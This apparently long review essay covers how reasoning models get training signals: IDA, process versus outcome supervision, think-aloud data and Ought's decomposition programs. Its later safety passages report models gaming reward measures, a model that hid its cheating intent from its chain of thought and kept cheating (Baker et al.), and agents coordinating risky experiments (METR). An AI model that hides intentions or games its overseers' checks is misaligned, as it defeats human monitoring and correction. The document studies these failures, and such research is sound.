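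People trained the model by writing summaries for it to imitate and by comparing pairs of its summaries. A second model learned from these comparisons to predict which summary people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the first model to write summaries that the second model scored highly. The evaluators judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given, which at higher levels was a set of shorter summaries, so they did not need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

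The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. For each book, two people each read it, wrote a summary, and rated the other's summary and the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the summaries from the best model scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but averaged much higher. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

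The model's summaries of whole books scored well below its work on any single level, because errors from every level accumulated in the final summary. The model also had to work from its own earlier summaries, which differed from the ones in its training data. Wu and colleagues generally found that more training on the lowest level improved the model's work on the level above.

Training on the higher levels achieved surprisingly little. A version of the model trained only on the opening passages of each book, usually 10 to 13, and on the step that combined their summaries did about as well as a version trained on the whole tree. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill at small tasks can carry over to larger ones of the same kind. But it also means that human feedback on the hardest steps, the ones that decomposition is supposed to make possible, did not visibly improve the result.

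Another test measured how much information the summaries lost. Wu and colleagues gave summaries to a separate question-answering model and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the longer summaries one level below. A system that searched the full text had scored 32.0.

The model made some errors because it saw a passage without the surrounding text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a woman for her hand. The wider scene shows that he means a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. Growing resentment can also be lost, even when it is a major theme of the book, if each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. In a mystery, a summary may leave out an important detail because it looks trivial until the last chapter.

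Wu and colleagues never trained a single model to turn a book directly into a summary. GPT-3 could not read a whole book at once, and the gain in speed would have been small anyway. In the tenfold example, the first round reads 100,000 words and the later rounds about 11,000, so a direct model could skip only about a tenth of the reading. Distillation saves much more when the tree expands a short question into a huge amount of work. Language models can now read an entire novel at once, so book length no longer rules out a direct model, and much of the reason for splitting the book up is gone.

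### Does this throw away the small steps?

One reader of the 2018 talk thought the plan was circular. Ought wanted to record small steps because it is hard to teach a model good reasoning from questions and final answers alone. But some tasks need far too many small steps, so Ought would train a second model on just the tree's questions and final answers, the kind of data it had set out to avoid. The reader saw the point of splitting a task too difficult for one person, but thought that if experts could answer the question by thinking normally, using their answers would be cheaper and would give the model the same kind of data.

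Christiano's case for Ought's work rests on factored evaluation, in which a person splits up the checking of experts' answers so that she can reward good work she couldn't have judged alone. The splitting is meant to produce a better reward or a better answer for the model to imitate, so it is useful even if the trained model uses none of the steps.

Christiano and colleagues discuss the example of designing a public transport system. A model could imitate planners' opinions, but these may be far from the best possible. It could learn from results, but each would take about ten years to arrive. People can instead split the comparison between designs into questions they can work on, such as what similar projects cost or which passengers each design would serve badly. They also have to decide how much a shorter journey for one group is worth compared with a longer one for another. The model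 can then learn from the combined answer, which nobody could have given at the start.

This answers the reader's objection to splitting tasks when they are too hard to judge as a whole, but the objection still holds when an expert could answer the question well alone. Even Christiano's example needs splitting to help only a little, because if ten copies working together do slightly better than one, their answers can still improve the next model.

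The reply does less for Ought's original hope of making the reasoning itself trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that training discards the tree and that the model will generally reach its answers in some other way. They considered this freedom important because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately. But two models can give the same answers in training for different reasons. One may have learned to compare transport systems, and the other to predict which answers evaluators prefer. Ought's *AMA* describes this danger for any system whose whole computation has been optimised against a feedback signal. During training, the signal can't distinguish a system with good intent from one that is faking it. Training data from a careful tree improves the signal but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

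A developer could keep the slow procedure and run it on a random sample of questions to see where the fast model's answers differ. This would catch ordinary errors in how the model imitates the procedure. It would be less useful against a model that behaves well only on the kinds of questions people are likely to sample, and it can't catch mistakes in the procedure itself.

### Stuhlmüller's corrections

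Stuhlmüller later wrote that he would change the talk to describe distillation with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Imitation is easier to explain, but he thought a system would ultimately need reinforcement learning to compete with other approaches. Christiano had similarly suspected in 2016 that a system trained only to predict what a person would say probably can't use all of its learning algorithm's ability, whereas one trained to earn the person's approval probably can.

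The book experiment gives some support to this. On short passages, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained to imitate 10,000 written summaries. When both had twice as much data, the model that also used comparisons was clearly better. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as summaries.

But reinforcement learning may weaken the case for safety. One commenter on the summary of IDA thought the method was safe if each model imitated the team before it, but unsafe if each model tried to maximise a reward given by the team, which is the version Stuhlmüller expected to be competitive. A good imitator stays close to what a group of people would do, whereas a model that maximises a reward looks for whatever scores highest, including answers that no member of the group would have given and whose faults the group may not notice.

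He also thought the talk had mixed up three ideas. In the first, a model works in a workspace that people can read and learns to take steps that an expert, perhaps with help, would approve. In the second, distillation, a model learns only the answers of a large tree. The third, transparency, means examining the trained model's internals to check that it does what its overseer demonstrated or rewarded.

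People can approve individual steps only if there are few enough for someone to take and record. An exponentially large tree has too many steps for that, so a model can learn the tree's answers but can't imitate its steps one by one. Getting the benefit of such a tree therefore means giving up readable steps and relying on transparency methods to find out what the model has learned.

Another correction concerned how much human data is needed. When experts split a question, they in effect write a procedure that software can apply to large outside datasets to produce many more questions and answers. The 2018 experiments did this on a small scale, using 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert per task to generate all the training answers. Stuhlmüller also suggested training the model on ordinary text first.

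He was more critical of his own examples. In the talk, he had broken questions into parts, but these were questions such as rough numerical estimates, which a person already knows a sensible method for answering. For problems far beyond the overseer's abilities, people would have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with new concepts, which he thought would be harder to get right.

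### Keeping the steps instead

Reasoning models avoid part of this trade-off by writing out their steps for each question. This is slower than answering directly, but the models can spend more computation on harder questions, as the third project of 2019 proposed. People can read the chain of thought, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee that the written steps are the ones that produced it.

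In the memory experiment by Yan and colleagues, imitating recorded steps produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning did as well or somewhat better. This fits Stuhlmüller's view that imitation can achieve a lot but reinforcement learning may achieve more. However, the imitating model learned from a much stronger one, and reinforcement learning relied on known correct answers. IDA is meant to work without either kind of help, because its teacher is a person working with copies of the model on questions whose answers nobody has.

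## Where the training signal comes from

Training a model requires a signal, meaning information about which outputs are better than others. For reasoning, developers can get this signal from records of people thinking, judgments about a model's individual steps, or final answers alone. Records of thinking are the most detailed and take the most work to produce. Final answers take little work to check, but a single number or verdict contains little information about the reasoning behind it.

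### Recording people's thoughts

Psychologists have long used the think-aloud method, in which people say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on transcripts of people thinking aloud for the General Problem Solver, a program they described in 1961. But researchers had to turn each transcript into a series of steps by hand, so most studies had only a few participants.

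In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this work. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, one solution is (5 + 3 − 2) × 4. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the player had tried. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in less than two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

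The recordings were cheap too. Participants received $6.35 plus small bonuses for ten attempts, or about 82 cents in base pay per usable attempt. Nearly a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game. Thinking aloud made people about seven seconds slower, but Wurgaft and colleagues found no evidence that it changed which problems were hard.

A model that imitated these records would also learn people's blind spots. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division and 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. Players who set one subgoal, such as making 12 first, succeeded more often than those who set none (65% vs. 53%), but only 9% of attempts included any subgoals. This benefit was weaker or absent when other language models coded the transcripts. A developer could train on successful attempts only, but that would discard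 about half the data.

MIRI wanted records of much longer stretches of thought. In November 2021, it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which asked writers to run text adventure games and write down the thinking behind each new piece of story (MIRI, 2021). In MIRI's example, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout at breakfast. The writer notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The player sees only the roommate's remark that he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

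MIRI wanted notes that writers had used to construct the story, not explanations added afterwards. It planned to train a language model to predict the notes from the story so far, and then to predict the next passage from both. If this worked, an operator could control the story by changing a note, for example to let the roommate know about the zombie. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but wanted to find out how far models could work this way.

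Each step needed about 250 words of notes for 50 words of story. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write a game of 1,000 steps, and that the project would need about 100 such games, or 20 years of one author's work. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and a total of $1 million for the next hundred. That is $10 to $20 per step, compared with less than a dollar for a whole attempt at the Game of 24.

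MIRI closed the project in May 2024. According to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had hoped to get a new type of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. Machine learning had also moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful. The project is therefore evidence about how hard it is to collect such records, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from them.

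Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, avoided the cost by generating the thoughts automatically. Their agent moved through a simulated grid of nine rooms on missions such as finding a box behind a locked door. A hand-written program could already solve these missions, and Hu and Clune translated its internal plans into short sentences such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million demonstrations that paired every action with a thought. Training minimised the following sum over all time steps t:

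Σ [ −α × log P(thoughtₜ | mission, observations so far, earlier thoughts) − log P(actionₜ | mission, observations so far, thoughtₜ) ]

The first part penalises the agent for giving the demonstrator's thought a low probability, and the second does the same for the action. The constant α, set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count.

The agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate than one trained on actions alone, and its advantage grew on missions unlike those in training. An agent of the same size that had no thoughts to imitate also did worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the difference. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, it succeeded on nearly every mission, which shows that the thoughts influenced its actions. Stopping the agent whenever its thoughts included a plan to take a forbidden action, such as picking up a ball, prevented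 almost all of these actions without retraining.

These thoughts were ideal training data because they described the plan that had produced the demonstrator's actions. Hu and Clune hoped eventually to use online videos of people talking while they play games or do other tasks. But a player's commentary may leave out the reasons for a move or invent them, and it will include irrelevant remarks, such as requests to subscribe to the channel. Hu and Clune expected filtering and the quantity of data to deal with irrelevant remarks, though neither would supply reasons that the player never mentioned.

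An agent trained only on perfect records never practises recovering from a bad idea. An early version of the agent always saw the solver's correct thoughts during training, and in tests it went back and forth between wrong plans. Hu and Clune solved this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training.

### How human and model reasoning differ

Records of human thinking might still contain something that the reasoning of current models lacks. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 think-aloud records from people working on 30 problems and 450 chains of thought from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored each record from 0 to 2 for 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards. The researchers then adjusted the scores for length.

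When people got an answer wrong, their reasoning was usually visibly less coherent. Their average coherence score was 1.81 for correct answers and 1.02 for incorrect ones, while the models' score fell only from 1.94 to 1.76. The models' score for checking steps fell from 0.79 to 0.21, much more than people's did. Someone looking for mistakes in a model's reasoning may therefore learn more from missing checks than from contradictions.

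People mentioned the limits of their own knowledge more often on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while models did the opposite. Models also checked their work much less on open-ended problems. Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work mainly where training on verifiable answers has rewarded them for it. The comparison can't establish this, because it didn't vary how the models were trained. It also compares people's speech with models' writing, and people often leave familiar steps unspoken.

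If developers had models write the missing human records, training on that text would probably leave out much of the hesitation that makes the human records distinctive. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested something close to this by giving a model part of a student's work and asking it for the student's next spoken thought. Its subtitle summarises the results as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident".

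### Marking the steps

People can also judge a model's reasoning instead of writing down their own. Suppose a class has 24 pupils. Half of them walk to school, a third of the rest cycle, and the others take the bus. How many take the bus? Twelve pupils don't walk and four of these cycle, so eight take the bus. A model might get the same answer by a different route:

| The model's step | Label based on the final answer | Label based on the steps |
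|---|---|---|
| Half of 24 is 12, so 12 pupils walk | Correct | Correct |
| A third of 24 is 8, so 8 take the bus | Correct | Incorrect |
| The answer is 8 | Correct | Incorrect |

The model calculated a third of the whole class instead of a third of the rest, and gave that as the number of bus passengers instead of cyclists. Outcome supervision rewards all three steps because the answer is right. The faulty method also works for classes of other sizes, because the bus passengers are two-thirds of half the class, which is a third. But if a quarter of the rest cycled, nine pupils would take the bus and the faulty method would give six. Process supervision would have penalised the mistake on the original problem.

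In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on such problems. They showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. They then labelled every step before the mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

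Uesato and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates whether the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which estimates whether a solution will reach the right answer. For each test problem, the main model wrote 96 solutions and the system chose one, either by using a reward model's scores or by taking the most common answer. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers that came with at least one wrong step.

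| How the main model learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

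The source of the training signal had little effect on the number of right answers but a large effect on the quality of the reasoning. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from imitating human-written solutions. The thousands of labels on individual steps reduced flawed reasoning only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators.

One reason is that the outcome reward model had partly learned to judge steps by itself. Its predictions agreed better with the annotators' labels than with the final-answer labels it had been trained on. In school arithmetic, right answers usually come from right steps, so a model can predict the answer well by recognising sound steps. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold for other problems. It seems especially unlikely to hold where bad arguments often reach popular conclusions.

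The reward models also helped the systems decide when not to answer. The best systems got just under 13% of answers wrong, but only 2.7% when they could skip the 30% of questions whose answers were least certain.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 80 times as many labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with around 800,000 judgments on steps in solutions to harder, competition-style mathematics problems. When choosing among many solutions to each problem, their process reward model picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. On these problems, judging the steps improved the answers as well as the reasoning.

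### Labelling steps automatically

Human labels are expensive, especially when only experts can follow the reasoning. A common alternative is to let a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If N is the number of continuations, the value of the solution up to step t is

V(t) = (continuations from step t that reach the right answer) / N

A step gets a good label if it raises this value or keeps it high. No one has to read the step, but someone still has to know the right answer.

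In the bus problem, suppose 30 of 50 continuations from the first step reach the right answer. After the model writes that a third of 24 is 8 and that 8 pupils take the bus, perhaps 49 of 50 do. The wrong step raises the value from 0.60 to 0.98, so the method rewards it. These labels identify steps that lead to right answers, and some of those steps are invalid.

The method also needs a lot of computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses 50 continuations per step, or 1,000 for a 20-step solution. It has a different purpose, so it counts how many continuations reach the model's original answer, whether or not that answer is right. This count measures how far each step settles the answer, and the paper compares it with how important the step looks to a judge.

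### Rewarding only the answer

Developers have mostly trained reasoning models by rewarding outcomes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises training recipes that reward a model when its chain of thought ends in the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, using fixed rules that checked the answer and the format of the output, but not the content of the reasoning. Kimi K1.5, another reasoning model, was trained in largely the same way.

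DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the bus problem give the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If one of the correct attempts used the faulty method, training strengthens that method just as much as the sound one.

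This signal takes little work to collect because a developer can use one known answer to score any number of attempts. The model can also find methods that no annotator would have demonstrated. The main drawbacks are the computation required and the restriction to questions whose answers a program can check.

In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and deciding whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were hard to collect at the necessary scale. A model could also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek did find process reward models good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them. The results are compatible because a reward model that makes occasional mistakes can still pick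 well from a fixed set of solutions, but is less reliable when training keeps searching for solutions it overrates.

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about human-written reasoning. In a video released in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, a researcher at the company recalled realising that training a model with reinforcement learning to improve its own chains of thought could work even better than training it on chains written by people. The remark was informal and gave no figures, but it fits the direction the field took.

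Training still relied partly on human examples. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand long, readable examples, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up. Outcome rewards also depend on human text, because they mainly select and extend what the underlying language model has already learned from it.

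### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Puduppully and colleagues tested how closely right answers correlate with valid reasoning, using artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. In one problem, the model must find the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. The marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a model can add the wrong quantity and still get every calculation and the final answer right. The program rejects such a solution because it also checks that each step uses the right quantities.

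The researchers trained small models, about the size of the original GPT-2, to imitate solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested the models on longer problems. Some models learned from valid solutions, some from partly shuffled solutions, and some from solutions to unrelated problems, though always with the right final answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Solutions used in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
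|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Shuffled (10% setting) | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Even for the models trained on valid solutions, 31.6% of right answers on the longest problems came with invalid steps. More than half of these solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic and were invalid only because they used the wrong quantities. Imitating good reasoning, like training on outcomes, therefore does not guarantee good reasoning on harder problems.

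The models trained on unrelated solutions must have worked out their answers without help from the facts in the written steps. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. Small models can apparently do a few operations internally but need useful text for longer problems. People who want to read a model's reasoning on hard tasks may not be able to follow that text, because training on shuffled solutions worked as well as training on valid ones, even though none of the resulting chains passed the check.

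Puduppully and colleagues stress that a model may reason well internally while writing something invalid, and that they did not measure whether the text matched the internal process. The models were also tiny and had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Still, the experiment shows that neither a right answer nor tidy arithmetic establishes that the written reasoning is valid.

### The safety case for supervising steps

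Ought favoured process supervision partly because it feared that systems would game the measures used to score their results. For example, if developers rewarded a system for advice on trades, product launches and hiring that raised a company's profits, it might learn to distort the accounts or mislead a regulator. Ought expected this danger to grow as systems become more capable, because developers can only measure whether results seem good, not whether they are.

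With process supervision, people assess each proposed decision before anyone carries it out, using AI tools to examine the reasons for it. A harmful plan can succeed only if people approve its steps. Ought called this "safety by construction" and compared it to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

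The argument depends on people being able to recognise a bad step, but Barnes and Christiano had already found long arguments in which nobody could locate the flaw. It also depends on the approved steps being the ones that produce the result. This second condition holds fairly well in Ought's preferred design, which uses separate models with limited roles. For example, a model that condenses search results has to work from the passages it receives. In a single reasoning model, each new word depends on internal calculations as well as on the visible text, so approving the text gives less control over what the model does.

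Ought also saw that process-based systems would be hard to preserve. A developer can nearly always improve a chosen measure of performance by training all the parts together, but the parts then stop playing the separate roles that made them understandable. Ought imagined a system that reviews every proposed change to itself and rejects those that blur these roles. It admitted that this would work only within individual systems whose parts had clearly defined roles. More modestly, it hoped that most systems would be largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome training.

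Reasoning models moved the other way, towards outcome training with a chain of thought that people can read. That text has helped people find out what a model did. Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents and found agents coordinating and recruiting others into risky experiments. In its reasoning, one agent considered sacrificing its own success for the group. Investigators could hardly have learned this from the agents' final answers.

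But a chain of thought without warning signs is much weaker evidence. Earlier experiments cited by Puduppully and colleagues found that models often don't mention factors that influenced their answers. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) finds that longer reasoning makes models' strategies more human-like, but says it is unclear how the written text relates to the underlying computation. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Outcome training doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning informative to readers, so the reasoning can become harder to monitor even as the answers improve.

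Rewarding a model for thoughts that look acceptable is a risky remedy. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out of its chain of thought but continued to cheat. A developer who wants to use the chain of thought to detect misconduct therefore has a reason not to train on it, which is nearly the opposite of what Ought recommended. Ought's argument is stronger for systems whose parts can exchange information only through text that people can inspect.

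### Questions without an answer key

For questions whose answers no program can check, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model judge whether each answer meets them. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Ought's example of a literature review can be turned into such a rubric. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them:

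| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Specifies the kind of supplement and the hoped-for benefit | 1 |
| Relies on randomised trials or on an analysis that combines them | 3 |
| Uses studies of people similar to the person asking | 2 |
| Mentions serious criticisms of the studies | 2 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the last scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Experts write the rubric only once, and the judge can then apply it to thousands of answers. The criteria can cover the method as well as the conclusion, so a rubric can combine outcome and process supervision.

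The score still depends on what the judge can detect. An answer that cites a nonexistent randomised trial meets the second criterion unless the judge looks the trial up. A model in training will produce more of whatever the judge accepts, including confident descriptions of weak studies. Weighting the criteria differently doesn't help. A judge with a search tool would catch invented trials, but deciding whether a real study applies to a particular person takes further judgment.

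Developers can instead give the judge a reference answer for comparison. Li and colleagues' study shows a difficulty with this approach, although they used it for evaluation rather than training. They gave models instructions based on the structure of successful reasoning, such as identifying the conflicting values in a dilemma before listing ways to resolve it. The instructions raised the accuracy of the strongest group of models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas.

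Dilemmas have no agreed solution, so GPT-4.1 judged the "accuracy" of answers by comparing them with a reference written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect answers becoming more like Claude's rather than better reasoning. If developers used such scores as rewards, a model could learn the preferences and mistakes of the model that wrote the references.

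A developer can test for this by asking people to judge a sample of the answers, sometimes with the help of model-written critiques. Quick ratings would not be enough, since people may reward the same features as the judge. The raters need to have read the studies on iron or thought the dilemma through, so the developer has to collect the slow judgments that Evans and colleagues found expensive.

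## Language-model programs for research questions

A developer can also make a language model reason in steps without training it further, by writing an ordinary program that calls the model once for each step. Ought wrote such programs to answer questions about scientific papers. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, call them recipes and teach readers to write them. Their basic recipe for finding an answer in a paper is short:

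1. Split the paper into paragraphs.
2. For each paragraph, ask the model whether it answers the question, and record the probability that the model gives to "Yes".
3. Keep the three paragraphs with the highest probabilities.
4. Give the model only these paragraphs and ask it the question.

The tutorial's example is a paper on a trial that gave an antibiotic to preschool children in sub-Saharan Africa. For the question "What was the study population?", the paper's first paragraph scores 2% and a later one scores 47%. Longer recipes add model calls that extract details, combine answers from several passages or check the result.

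A model can carry out every step of a recipe, but a person can also type in the answers, or see the model's answer to each step and change it. Each call is therefore much like an isolated worker in factored cognition.

### Did this trial use a placebo?

A placebo is an imitation treatment that lacks the active ingredient. Researchers give it to the control group so that participants can't tell whether they are getting the real treatment. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, traced how a program works out whether the antibiotic trial used one. The trial's researchers had assigned communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either azithromycin or a placebo. Slightly simplified, the run looks like this:

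| Step | Question or rule | Result | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of these two paragraphs says more about the groups in the trial? (repeated for other pairs) | Paragraph 12 rather than paragraph 7 | Both paragraphs |
| 2 | What were the groups? | Azithromycin and placebo | The top-ranked paragraphs |
| 3 | What did each group receive? | The antibiotic, or the same liquid without the drug in an identical bottle | The passages used for each group |
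| 4 | Does either group look like a placebo group? | Yes | The model's reasons |
| 5 | Could participants tell which group they were in? | Yes | The answer beside the description from step 3 |
| 6 | Rule: if they could tell, return "unclear" | Unclear | The rule |
| 7 | Did the trial use a placebo, according to this paragraph? (asked of every paragraph) | "Yes" for some, "unclear" for others | Each paragraph with its verdict and reasons |
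| 8 | Rule: return "yes" if either line of reasoning says yes and the other doesn't contradict it | Yes | Both results |
| 9 | What was the placebo? | The liquid without the drug, bottled and labelled identically | The passages used |

The answer in step 5 looks wrong, since participants could hardly have told identical bottles apart. The final answer is correct, so someone who saw only that would not have noticed the problem. Reppert and colleagues found that whenever the program identified a likely placebo group, it returned "unclear" on the grounds that participants might have recognised the placebo. Steps 1 to 6 imitated how the researchers themselves read papers, but nearly all the program's success came from step 7.

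They discovered this with the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool that Ought (2022) released with the tutorial. ICE records every call in a run, even if there are thousands, and displays them as an expandable tree. A table lists all the calls of one kind, such as every paragraph's verdict. Selecting a call shows its exact input and output and the code behind it, with colours marking the text that the program inserted into the prompt.

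### Repairing the step that failed

Reppert and colleagues used ICE in a loop that they called iterated decomposition:

1. Write the simplest program that could do the task.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Mark its answers.
4. Trace each wrong answer back to the step that caused it.
5. Fix that step, for example by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and run the program again.

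The researchers started from the method that Elicit used at the time. A small ranking model picked the paragraph it rated most relevant, and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. On the placebo question, this method gave the wrong answer for 14 of 48 trials, each time because the ranking model had missed the clearest statement that the trial had used a placebo. The researchers therefore made the program check every paragraph for an answer.

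They applied the loop to two tasks about medical trials, then tried the resulting program on questions about language-processing papers. All the results below come from papers held back for testing.

| Question | Test cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
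| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These accuracies are now of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. Even then, splitting the question contributed little to the most impressive figure. A few lines of code that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, only two trials fewer than the program with hundreds of model calls. But the keyword search described only 10% of the placebos correctly, so the program was much more useful for describing placebos, which was the harder question.

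On the question about sticking to a treatment, the starting method was 53% accurate. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, because papers reported adherence for only 56 of the 135 groups. Most errors again came from missed passages. To fix this, the researchers replaced the ranking model with a method that needed no training. They measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" after each paragraph, and kept the paragraphs where it was low. This raised accuracy to 61%.

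The remaining errors were often answers with too little detail, such as "good compliance" where the paper also gave the average daily intake. Adding worked examples by experts to the prompt raised accuracy to 70%. Two other attempted fixes each lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. One discarded redundant passages, and the other added background from earlier paragraphs.

Worked examples, which are not a form of decomposition, thus accounted for about half of the improvement on this question and 14 of the 31 percentage points gained on the language-processing papers. However, the researchers had not designed the program for those papers, so its success there is some evidence that the method carries over to new fields.

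The loop depends on correct answers. For the trials, two contractors wrote an answer to each question and an Ought employee produced the final version, often after substantial changes. The method can therefore improve a program on questions people already know how to answer, so that the program can handle many more papers, but it helps less with questions people can't answer, which was the problem amplification was meant to solve.

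### Checking a summary claim by claim

Splitting can also help after a model has written an answer. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, looked for hallucinations in summaries, meaning claims that the source material does not support, even if they happen to be true. One model call splits the summary into claims, and separate calls estimate the probability that the sources support each claim. The program then multiplies the probabilities:

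P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

If four of a summary's five claims score 95% and the other scores 20%, multiplying the scores gives the whole summary 16%. George and Stuhlmüller multiplied the scores because they assumed, for simplicity, that errors are independent.

Tests of the method used 4,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark in which some summaries contain a subtle hallucination. ChatGPT classified 71.2% of them correctly when it checked each claim in a separate call, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one reply, so separating the checks improved its accuracy. GPT-4 classified 76.2% correctly with separate checks and 75.5% with an ordinary chain of thought, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

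The next test used 200 real searches from Elicit. Models summarised eight abstracts for each search, and the program checked every sentence that cited a paper. George and Stuhlmüller reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's classifications by hand. They agreed with all the claims it classified as supported but only 66% of those it classified as unsupported, so they reduced the reported error counts by a third. The program also passed its criticisms back to the model, which revised its summary.

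| Model | Estimated hallucinations per summary | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

When GPT-4 looked for false claims in its whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. This result favors separate checks, but their benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the same kind of check both produced the criticisms and counted the remaining errors. It could miss the same hallucination both times.

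These 2023 error rates are also weak evidence about current models, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. One abstract described a study of whether certain family doctors got shorter waiting times for their patients but did not give the result, and the summary stated that they did. George and Stuhlmüller thought they would probably have missed many such errors without GPT-4's criticisms. Non-expert contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims.

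### Elicit's figures and independent tests

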